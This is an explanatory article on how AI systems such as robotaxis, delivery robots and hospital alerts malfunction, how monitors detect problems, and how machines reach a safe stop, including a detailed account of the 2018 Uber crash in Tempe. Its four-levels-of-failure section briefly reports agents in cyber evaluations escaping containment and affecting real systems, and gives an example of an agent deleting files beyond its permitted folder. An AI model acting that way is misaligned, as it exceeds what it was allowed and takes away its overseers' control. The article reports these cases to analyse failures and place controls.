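# Safety protocols for AI malfunctions and the reliability of AI systems under different conditions of use

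## What counts as a malfunction, and what does reliability mean?

Safety protocols for AI malfunctions are how a deployed AI system and the people responsible for it notice that something has gone wrong, limit the harm and return to normal operation. For example, a robotaxi pulls over when a sensor fails, or a hospital switches off an alert that has started to fire for the wrong patients. A company might cut off the access of an AI agent, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools that can change files, accounts or other systems. Reliability is how often a system does its job, and under which conditions. Deciding how much protection a system needs requires some idea of how it will fail and how often.

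Most of the vocabulary for malfunction and reliability is older than the AI systems it now describes. A joint committee of computer engineers began work on it in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the definitions in full. The car industry later added a distinction that suits AI particularly well.

### From fault to failure

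A delivery robot is carrying groceries along a pavement when a passing van throws mud over part of its front camera. The mud is a fault, meaning a defect or abnormal condition in a component. It has no effect while the covered part of the lens points at a blank wall, and Avižienis and colleagues call a fault in this state dormant. Then the robot approaches a child's scooter, which the mud hides from the camera, and the robot's internal map shows empty pavement where the scooter is. This incorrect internal state is an error. A failure occurs only when the robot hits the scooter, because a failure is the event in which a system stops doing its job or does something unacceptable.

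The chain can break at any link. The next camera frame may overwrite the bad patch of the map, a second sensor may pick up the scooter, or the route may turn off before it. Many errors never cause a failure. The chain can also grow, because the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it. The camera's bad picture reaches the planning software as an external fault, and a robot stuck on a scooter is a fault in the grocer's delivery service. An external fault such as mud starts the chain only if the system already has a weakness, here the lack of a wiper or of any check for a blocked lens. That weakness is usually what an engineer can fix.

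Failures also differ in whether the system warns the user. A failure is signalled when, for example, a robot halts and sends a warning. Unsignalled failures, such as a robot carrying on with a wrong map, are generally worse because nobody knows to step in. The warning mechanism can also fail, by raising a false alarm or staying silent.

"Malfunction" is a looser term. Avižienis and colleagues mention it as a name for certain failures. According to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines malfunctioning behaviour as failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. The most useful definition for AI is the broadest one, which counts any failure of a deployed system to behave as intended, whatever the cause.

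### Faults and performance limitations

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from broken hardware and defective software, on the assumption that a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Its companion standard, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), does not rely on that assumption and covers hazards in systems free of such faults. A function may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, an algorithm may cope badly with variation in its sensor input, or decision software may behave in a way that people on the road do not expect. The standard's term is "functional insufficiency", which includes both gaps in the specification and limits of the technology. A plainer name is "performance limitation", meaning that every component works as built but the system still cannot handle the situation.

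Both standards are for road vehicles, but the division also applies to the robot. If the camera's circuit board dies, that is a fault. If the camera works properly but low evening sun hides a glass door, that is a performance limitation, and replacing parts will not fix it. Mud on the lens is harder to classify because the lens is in an abnormal condition but the electronics work as built. ISO also doesn't fully separate the two categories. It puts the effects of weather and surroundings under both standards, and it concedes that its insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, meaning faults of design.

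A robotaxi crash that Koopman and Widen describe is even harder to classify as a bug or a limitation. The car was following an articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the rear half, which the sensors had detected, and the car ran into the rear. The distinction matters to engineers, if not to passengers, because it determines whether the engineers should look for a mistake in the code or a kind of vehicle that nobody had planned for.

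Sometimes the fault lies in what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen also mention a driving automation system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did what its designers wanted, but it broke traffic law and led to a recall, a formal correction of a safety defect in products already in use. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such cases by judging failure against the system's function rather than its written specification. They acknowledge that people may then recognise a failure only by its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one.

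### Why learned systems fail without breaking

Many AI failures are of this kind, with nothing broken, because of how people build the systems. Engineers write down what a conventional component must do. For a machine-learning component, the training examples serve as the specification, and no set of examples covers every possible input, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. Between the examples, engineers rely on smoothness, meaning that an input between two known ones should get a response between theirs. Some learning methods do not guarantee this. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) similarly notes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A model may therefore go wrong without any faulty line of code.

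The National Academies list the usual causes of wrong outputs. Training data has gaps, and learning methods sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. People labeling images put some boxes in the wrong place. Models also pick up accidental cues. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use, makes all of this worse. It has three main causes. The training data may not cover all the conditions in which the system must work, as when a model trained on clear photographs of stop signs has to recognize them in a storm. The model may have been trained on simulations, which differ from real conditions. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital for military veterans installs an imaging system trained at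 a university hospital. This last change is easy to overlook because each veteran may resemble somebody in the training data, but the error rate still rises because the types of patient the model handles badly are now more common.

Ordinary faults still occur. Khlaaf cites a case in which a coding error, a "not a number" value, caused uncontrolled acceleration. The argument that performance limitations are important is based on how they cause accidents, not on figures for the share of accidents caused by them or by ordinary faults.

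### Reliability, and what a claim about it needs

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. If T is the time of the first failure, the reliability at time t is R(t) = P(T > t). If each use fails independently with probability p, the reliability over n uses is (1 − p)^n. Under this formula, a robot that completes 99.9 per cent of its deliveries has about a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 deliveries without a failure.

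Even that figure means little by itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a "reliability triangle" made up of a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions of use) and evidence. A reliability claim that lacks any of the three is meaningless.

Pan and colleagues would count unacceptable conduct, including unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy, as failure alongside wrong results. By that definition, a robot that makes its delivery but blocks a wheelchair ramp for twenty minutes on the way may have failed. For systems that generate text, they go further. They treat a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and they consider a system reliable when it declines to answer for lack of support. This standard is demanding, and it is awkward to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's fluent explanation may have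 little to do with how it reached its answer.

A reliability figure should specify the operating conditions, because a system that is 99.9 per cent reliable on dry summer pavements may be less reliable in January. It should also account for exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. Pan and colleagues analyse records from California, where companies testing driverless cars had to report every disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. These rates still depend on how failure is defined. If a car did something dangerous and its test driver failed to react, the incident would not be counted.

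### The operational design domain

Car engineers use the term operational design domain, or ODD, for the stated conditions in which a system's makers designed it to work. An invented ODD for a robotaxi might read as follows.

- **Place:** public streets inside a mapped area of one city; no motorways and no private drives.
- **Speed:** roads with a limit of up to 40 miles per hour.
- **Weather and light:** day and night; no snow, ice or standing water, and no fog that cuts visibility below 100 metres.
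- **Road state:** no streets that police, fire crews or builders have closed.
- **Users:** up to four passengers, with children only in the company of an adult.
- **Support:** a working data connection to staff who can advise the car from a distance.

A hospital alert can also have an operational design domain. It might cover adult patients on general wards, with vital signs no more than four hours old and a nurse free to examine the patient when the alert fires. Khlaaf proposed extending the concept from cars to AI systems in general, with headings for the application, the people involved and the points at which data enters. Khlaaf objects that general-purpose models have no such boundary, which leaves assessors with an endless list of possible uses, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

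An ODD protects people only if something enforces it. Traditional safety practice often left this to human judgement, such as a pilot's decision not to fly in bad weather. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car must itself refuse a trip outside the ODD. It must also respond acceptably when sudden fog puts it outside the ODD during a trip, typically by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop in a suitable place. The National Academies add that the software that recognises fog may itself be a learned component that makes errors, and that a system on a public road will meet new kinds of vehicle and object even when it stays inside its ODD.

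### Reliable, safe and available

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three properties: reliability is continuity of correct service, availability is readiness to provide it, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A ticket machine that crashes every hour and restarts within a second is highly available but not very reliable. A car that never leaves the garage is safe but useless as transport. Availability and safety can conflict, and designers then have to trade one for the other. If the delivery robot's makers have it stop whenever a camera image is unclear, it will hit fewer scooters but also deliver fewer groceries.

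Stopping is not always safe, because a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash may block a fire crew. Koopman and Widen write that San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and that the fire department later raised the number to 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of the incidents harmed a person, but delaying emergency crews still puts people at risk, and harm to those people would not appear in the car's crash statistics.

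A system can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a model that labels every dog on snow a bear gives the same wrong answer on every attempt. Researchers who evaluate AI agents therefore measure agreement between repeated attempts separately from accuracy.

### Inputs, copies and updates

Classical reliability figures come largely from hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and tend to recur under the same conditions. Nobody has a full list of the inputs that cause a learned model to fail. The model's failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur, so it depends on the setting, such as a street or a hospital ward, as well as on the model itself.

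Copies of an AI system share its weaknesses, so a thousand robotaxis on one software version can all misread the same kind of bus. Avižienis and colleagues call failures caused by such similar errors common-mode failures. They warn that an identical backup helps against a broken part, but a repeatable design fault requires a backup with a separate design. If two independent checkers each miss one error in 100, together they will miss one in 10,000. If both run the same model and miss the same errors, together they still miss one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

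When somebody changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow, evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer hold, so Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested. The same applies to a safety case, the written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Researchers disagree about how well older engineering methods apply to AI. Khlaaf rejects failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow, because it assumes that parts fail randomly and misses what emerges from the system as a whole. Pan and colleagues keep the method but extend it to cover memory, permissions and the interfaces between components. Khlaaf's objection is strong against calculating an AI system's failure rate from its parts, but weaker against using the extended method to find things to check.

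### Four levels of failure

That widened analysis sorts failures by where they arise. At the component level, the model, its data or the software around it produces a wrong output. Pan and colleagues include in this category a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation.

An agent's operating loop is the cycle of taking in information, planning, acting and checking the result. The loop can fail even when each output looks plausible. For example, it has failed if an agent's payment request times out and the agent keeps resending it without checking whether the first one went through.

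An agent commits a failure of conduct when it does something it did not have permission to do. For example, an agent told to tidy one folder fails in this way if it deletes files in another, even if it carries out the deletion competently.

The network and governance level covers groups of agents and the people who oversee them. If a second agent built on the same model reviews the first agent's work and passes the same mistake, the fault is in how the agents were arranged. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which violations of authority grew as agents delegated work down longer chains, even when they completed more of the tasks.

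One incident can span all four. In recent cyber evaluations, which test how well agents attack computer systems, some agents got past their containment and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues assign the discovery of a way out to the component level, the continued activity beyond the test area to the loop, the effects on real systems to conduct, and the weak oversight of the test to governance. The first assignment is debatable, since an agent that finds a way out has not obviously produced a wrong output. The scheme is more useful for deciding where to put controls than for counting failures. It is also too early to count them, because much of the evidence on loops, conduct and networks comes from simulated tasks or from faults that researchers planted, and no shared field records yet link such failures to hours of use or numbers of tool calls.

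## How does an AI system detect that something is wrong?

Controls on these failures can act only after something detects a problem. In a deployed system, this is usually a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the system during use and triggers a response when a measurement crosses a limit. The four main kinds of check are self-tests of hardware and software, comparison of present conditions with the ODD, estimates of the model's uncertainty, and monitoring of a whole fleet or service for gradual change. Each misses failures that another might catch.

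### Self-tests

A delivery robot's computer could freeze while its wheels are still turning. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a counter on a separate circuit that the control program must reset at short intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the circuit cuts power to the motors or restarts the computer. The robot can also test its memory at start-up and reject physically impossible readings, such as a battery temperature of minus 300 degrees Celsius.

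An AI system can detect a problem by comparing readings from different sensors. If a car's wheel sensors register walking pace while its satellite position stays the same, either one of the readings is wrong or the wheels are spinning on ice. Two conflicting readings do not show which sensor has failed. With a third sensor, the software can use the majority reading and ignore the one that differs.

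A watchdog timer shows only that the program is still running, and a program can reset it on schedule while steering the robot into a wall. Comparing sensors does not help if they are all wrong in the same way, as when fog obscures every camera's view. Self-tests check only for faults, so they miss performance limitations.

### Checking conditions against the ODD

To monitor a car's operational design domain (ODD), engineers turn each of its conditions into a limit that software can measure. They choose a signal for each limit, such as map position for place or a rain sensor for weather, and the monitor compares signals with limits throughout the trip. According to *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, the car counts as having left its ODD when a limit is violated. It then either hands control to a driver or, if nobody is there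 to drive, brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

Some conditions are easy to check. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railway applications, describes a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Its operational design domain (ODD) limits image brightness and allows a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of the workpiece of up to 5 millimetres. Weather on a public road is harder to check. The National Academies suggest training a detector on examples of all the ways a system could leave its ODD, so that the examples "surround" the ODD. Designers must then make the detector sensitive enough to catch nearly every exit without raising too many false alarms.

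An ODD monitor checks only the conditions on its list. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that such monitors may overlook a model's failures inside the permitted conditions. For example, perception software may misread an articulated bus on a dry street at noon, even though no limit on place, speed or weather has been broken. A limit is also useless if the software cannot recognise the condition it covers, a problem Waymo's cars have had with lane closures.

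### Confidence, disagreement and distance

An image classifier usually produces a score for each possible label, with the scores adding up to 1, and engineers treat the top score as the model's confidence. The simplest uncertainty monitor raises an alarm when this score falls below a threshold. However, when a neural network is wrong, its top score is often still very high.

Another method is to train several models for the same task, with different starting values or different samples of the data, and measure how far their answers differ. The National Academies favour such groups, called ensembles, for estimating the uncertainty caused by too little data. Where examples are scarce, the models tend to give different answers. They may still agree on a mistake they all learned from the same data.

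A monitor can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. Suppose a motor's current is three standard deviations from its usual value, its voltage is four, and the two normally vary independently. The combined distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which would be very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to measurements that vary together. Researchers call an input that lies too far from the training data "out-of-distribution".

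A model does not always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. Dario and colleagues give the example of software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. It may succeed on a kind of image it has never encountered and fail on one much like its training data. They therefore distinguish detectors of unfamiliar inputs from monitors meant to predict a particular model's errors. The same technique can often serve both purposes, but engineers should test it differently for each.

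### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be useful in two ways. It can be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. The National Academies explain that if software assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places where a pedestrian might be heading, the true destination must be in that set 99 per cent of the time. A score can also discriminate, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

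A system can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose two models each label 100 photographs and each gets 80 right. Model A reports 80 per cent confidence for every photograph. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to identify the 20 wrong labels. Model B reports 99 per cent confidence for the 80 photographs it gets right and 95 per cent for the 20 it gets wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, because a threshold of 97 per cent would flag all the wrong labels and no correct ones. Its calibration is poor, because the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence are never right.

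Model A's scores would help a hospital predict the number of errors, and Model B's would help it choose which scans a doctor should check. Engineers can often repair calibration with little extra data, according to the National Academies, but it must closely resemble the data the system will process in use. A distribution shift can therefore make the confidence scores misleading even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers now also measure both properties in AI agents.

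### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the answers but also lowers coverage. The figures below are for an invented system that receives 1,000 cases.

| Confidence required | Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
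|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 91 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 850 | 85% | 31 | 3.6% |
| 95% | 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

At the strictest setting, someone else has to handle 400 cases, which are likely to be the hardest. Six errors remain because the system assigned those answers high confidence. Selective prediction depends on discrimination, which Model A lacks, so any threshold would let through either all of its answers or none.

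In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested a monitor for software that detects people in photographs. Such a detector can fail silently by reporting an empty scene when someone is there. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model, and a mismatch suggests that the detector has missed somebody. They trained the monitor on photographs labelled according to whether the detector had found everyone.

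On 2,693 test photographs, the detector alone found 64.3 per cent of the people. In the photographs accepted by the monitor, which was set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent. It therefore still missed about 15 in every 100 people in photographs that the monitor had passed as safe. Three established methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs barely helped, raising the share of people found from 64.3 per cent to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. Most of the detector's misses were evidently in photographs that did not look unusual.

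The monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold and tested cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. The detector found 34.2 per cent of the people on average in the images their monitor accepted, compared with 32.8 per cent in those accepted by a method that measures distance to the nearest training examples. For the bad-weather images, which matter most for driving, the figures were 71.4 and 68.3 per cent. A monitor trained to predict failures on ordinary photographs may therefore offer much less protection after a distribution shift.

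### Can detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Tests on simpler machinery have also given mixed results. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) studied an electric motor in which a neural network replaces a physical sensor, estimating the rotor's position from currents and voltages. They disturbed the inputs with noise, constant offsets, delays and brief dropouts, and tried four out-of-distribution detectors.

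None of the four methods detected the dropouts, the stuck readings or the short spikes. Scholz and colleagues consider an alarm unnecessary in these cases because over 95 per cent of the network's estimates stayed within 3 degrees of the true position. The other disturbances were more worrying, and none of the methods fully met the researchers' requirements for detecting them. A simple distance measure did best against noise and changes in load, the Mahalanobis distance against delays, and a method based on histograms against constant offsets. The researchers recommend adding checks elsewhere in the system, such as testing whether sensor readings are plausible.

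*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports better results for a monitor called FAME, which caught 29 of 31 silent perception failures (93.5 per cent) and raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios. With only 31 failures tested, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to about 79 per cent.

Any measured detection rate depends on which failures the testers chose. As the National Academies stress, a novelty detector's error rate is valid only if the novelties in the test are representative of those that appear later, and nobody can check this before deployment.

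### Shared blind spots

A monitor that relies on the main system's perception inherits its mistakes. Suppose a robotaxi's safety check measures the distance to every object its perception software lists. If the software leaves a pedestrian off the list, the check reports that the road is clear. A fog detector that uses the same camera as the driving software has a similar weakness, because the same conditions may cause both to fail.

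A monitor that looks for unusual features inside the model can still miss unusual inputs, because a neural network learns to represent only what its training task requires. The National Academies call such networks "lazy" for this reason. If every lorry in the training photographs was upright, the network may never have learned to represent a lorry's orientation. An overturned lorry could then produce nearly the same internal features as an upright one, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

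A monitor is less likely to repeat the main system's errors if it uses different information, a different model or both. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with one monitor that compares the outputs of different perception models and another that checks for unfamiliar objects or behaviour. Both worked in an initial trial, but the researchers tested them separately and judged the results qualitatively. They had not yet validated the automatic switch to a fallback. Using different models gives limited protection if they share a camera, because mud on the lens affects them all. A monitor with its own sensors is more independent, but it costs more and needs rules for what happens when its output conflicts with the main system's.

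### Drift across a fleet or service

Some problems show up only across many cases. For example, a hospital alert may become slightly less accurate each month as the mix of patients changes. To detect such drift, the operator records a baseline while the system is working well, then compares each new batch of cases with it. The comparison covers the inputs, the confidence scores, how often staff override the system and, where possible, how often the system is wrong. When the difference is too large to be chance, somebody investigates.

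Detecting a change in an error rate takes a lot of data. Suppose an alert's error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. In 100 cases, the expected number of errors rises from two to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 10,000 cases, it rises from 200 to 300, while chance alone would typically move it by about 14. Data pooled from many hospitals or cars can therefore reveal a change that would not show up quickly in data from any one of them.

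Statistical tests for drift can also mislead. Many of them assume that the order of the records does not matter, but Pan and colleagues warn that records in a stream depend on one another. A hundred readings from one patient are less informative than one reading from each of a hundred patients, and a test that treats them as equivalent will raise too many alarms.

An operator who monitors only the inputs can miss a decline in the system's accuracy. If doctors begin treating an infection earlier, for example, the same temperature and heart rate may indicate a lower risk than before. The inputs look unchanged, so the operator discovers the problem only by checking outcomes, which may take weeks to arrive. Average accuracy can also hide a serious decline in a small group of patients. Even a good drift monitor detects a trend only after some of the failures have happened, so it can't replace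 checks on individual cases.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is outside the conditions a system can handle, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of these inputs but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In a million inputs, 1,000 are outside the conditions and the monitor catches 990 of them. It also raises false alarms on 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only about 9 per cent of its 10,980 alarms are real.

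The monitor is good by most standards, but real problems are so rare that false alarms outnumber them ten to one. Catching the last 1 per cent of bad inputs would hardly change that ratio. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would mean that about 91 per cent of alarms were real.

Proving a rate that low takes many trials. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but this shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 3.6 per cent. If the rate were 3.6 per cent and perception failed in 1 scenario in 1,000, about 1 alarm in 40 would be real.

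False alarms can be dangerous as well as annoying. *Taming Silent Failures* gives the example of a car that brakes suddenly on a clear highway. Perception errors also differ in their consequences. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) propose separate measures for phantom objects and missed objects. For a phantom object they calculate how much speed the car would lose, and for a missed object how hard it would have to brake. In two driving datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of perception errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a serious error. A monitor that reacted to every error would therefore interrupt many trips for little benefit. Kaul and colleagues caution, however, that their measures do not replace testing a complete driving system.

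A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. A camera that takes ten images a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image, raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If the monitor requires three alarms in a row and the false alarms are independent, this falls to roughly one a day. In practice they are not independent, because a shadow that triggers an alarm in one image will probably still be there in the next. Waiting also leaves the car less time to brake.

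Most monitors for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, check one frame at a time. But perception often fails gradually, for example as a pedestrian disappears behind parked vans, so monitoring a sequence of frames can provide earlier warning. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the detector's internal activity across frames. Its evaluation gives the false-alarm rate at several detection rates, which is more useful to a designer than a result at a single setting.

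### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving group built a delay into its software to deal with false alarms. The delay contributed to a crash on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of the group's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and she was not at a crosswalk. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified her as the car approached at about 45 miles per hour.

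| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary at first, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary at first, then moving along the next lane |
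| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road in time, but the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever its classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

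When Uber's self-driving software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. By then, the braking that the software was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, and the design ruled out emergency braking merely to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

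The Volvo had its own emergency braking, with separate sensors, but this braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

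That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators.

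Self-tests and an ODD monitor would not have helped. The system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and the car was on an approved route in permitted conditions. Uber's software enforced the route limits automatically but left the operator to judge the weather. The clearest warning was the changing classification. Dario and colleagues describe an existing monitor that checks for this kind of inconsistency, including labels that flip and objects that disappear. When a car cannot identify an object ahead, the National Academies recommend slowing down while the sensors gather more information. Uber's car kept going at about 44 miles per hour while its software repeatedly changed the label.

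Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable collision. The new software kept an object's previous positions when its label changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

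In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour.

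## What does a vehicle or robot do when it cannot continue safely?

An alarm is useful only if the machine can then do something safe. Uber's software in Tempe detected the emergency but had no response ready that could prevent the crash. Most machines on the ground respond by stopping in some way, but designers still have to decide where and how quickly the machine should stop, and which parts must keep working until it does. A bad choice can injure someone the original problem would not have harmed.

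### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the levels of driving automation in its document J3016. According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the 2018 edition defines the minimal risk condition as a condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle after performing the fallback. The purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip.

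This definition gives the purpose of the stop but not the place. The consortium points out that it contains no criteria for judging whether a particular stop is good enough. Stanford CIS (2022), a law school research centre, also calls the term ambiguous and takes it to cover both where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. According to *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, the right kind of stop depends on the ODD and the reason for stopping. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once.

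The consortium prefers parking out of traffic if the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and perceive its surroundings. The car should stop in its lane if it cannot reach the side of the road or should not try, for example because of a broken axle, large-scale contradictions between its sensors, or a flooded road ahead. In a traffic jam, the backup battery might also run out before the car reaches the shoulder. If the driving system has stopped working, the car can only brake to a halt, which J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy rather than a minimal risk condition.

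ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that bring a vehicle to a stop when it cannot continue safely. It sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

At Level 3 of J3016, a person must be ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a Level 3 car may pull onto a clear shoulder by itself but cannot guarantee that it will reach a minimal risk condition in every case. At Levels 4 and 5, the driving system must reach that condition without human help.

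Some problems do not require an immediate stop. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, sorted malfunctions into five "degraded states". The scheme appears in an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, attached to Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
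| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Completes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main self-driving functions | Slows gradually on a secondary system and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main self-driving functions | Brakes quickly in its lane |

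The more abilities the car has lost, the less distance it covers before stopping, because driving further depends on abilities that may be failing. But the scheme doesn't cover the car's surroundings, so a car that reached the fifth state on a railway crossing would stop on the tracks.

### Machines that may stop and machines that must keep working

A delivery robot at walking pace can cut the power to its wheels and be harmless within a second. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a failure leaves the machine in a safe state, usually by stopping it. An aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down, so it needs a fail-operational design, which keeps essential functions working after a failure, at least until the aircraft lands.

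A car at motorway speed is somewhere in between. At 120 kilometres per hour, with braking of 5 m/s², it needs 6.7 seconds and 111 metres to stop, and something must steer it and control the brakes throughout. Crossing two lanes of traffic to reach a shoulder might take half a minute. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium therefore wants a car capable of that speed to keep enough power in reserve for a controlled stop, and to have a way to stay still afterwards without power.

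How long a machine must keep working after a fault affects how much of it engineers have to duplicate. Two steering computers that check each other are enough if the machine can stop as soon as they disagree. If it has to keep moving, it needs either a third computer to settle the disagreement, as with sensors, or a reliable self-test in each of the two.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose a car has two steering channels, each of which fails on 1 trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip with probability (1/10,000)², or 1 in 100 million.

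Now suppose that 1 per cent of the failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as damage to a shared power cable. The probability of a shared failure is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million. A double failure is now about 100 times as likely as in the first calculation, and nearly all of that risk comes from shared causes.

Adding a third channel on the same cable would hardly help. All three channels would fail independently on only 1 trip in a trillion, but a cable fault would still disable all three on 1 trip in a million. Rerouting the wiring so that only 0.1 per cent of failures had a shared cause would cut the risk of a double failure to roughly a ninth.

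Engineers call these common-cause failures. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium gives the example of an insect swarm that knocks out several sensors at once. Separate batteries, separate wiring, and sensors that work on different physical principles reduce the shared fraction, though they add cost and weight. The 1 per cent figure is only an assumption, and it would be far too low for two channels that run the same learned model.

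### A simple controller behind a complex one

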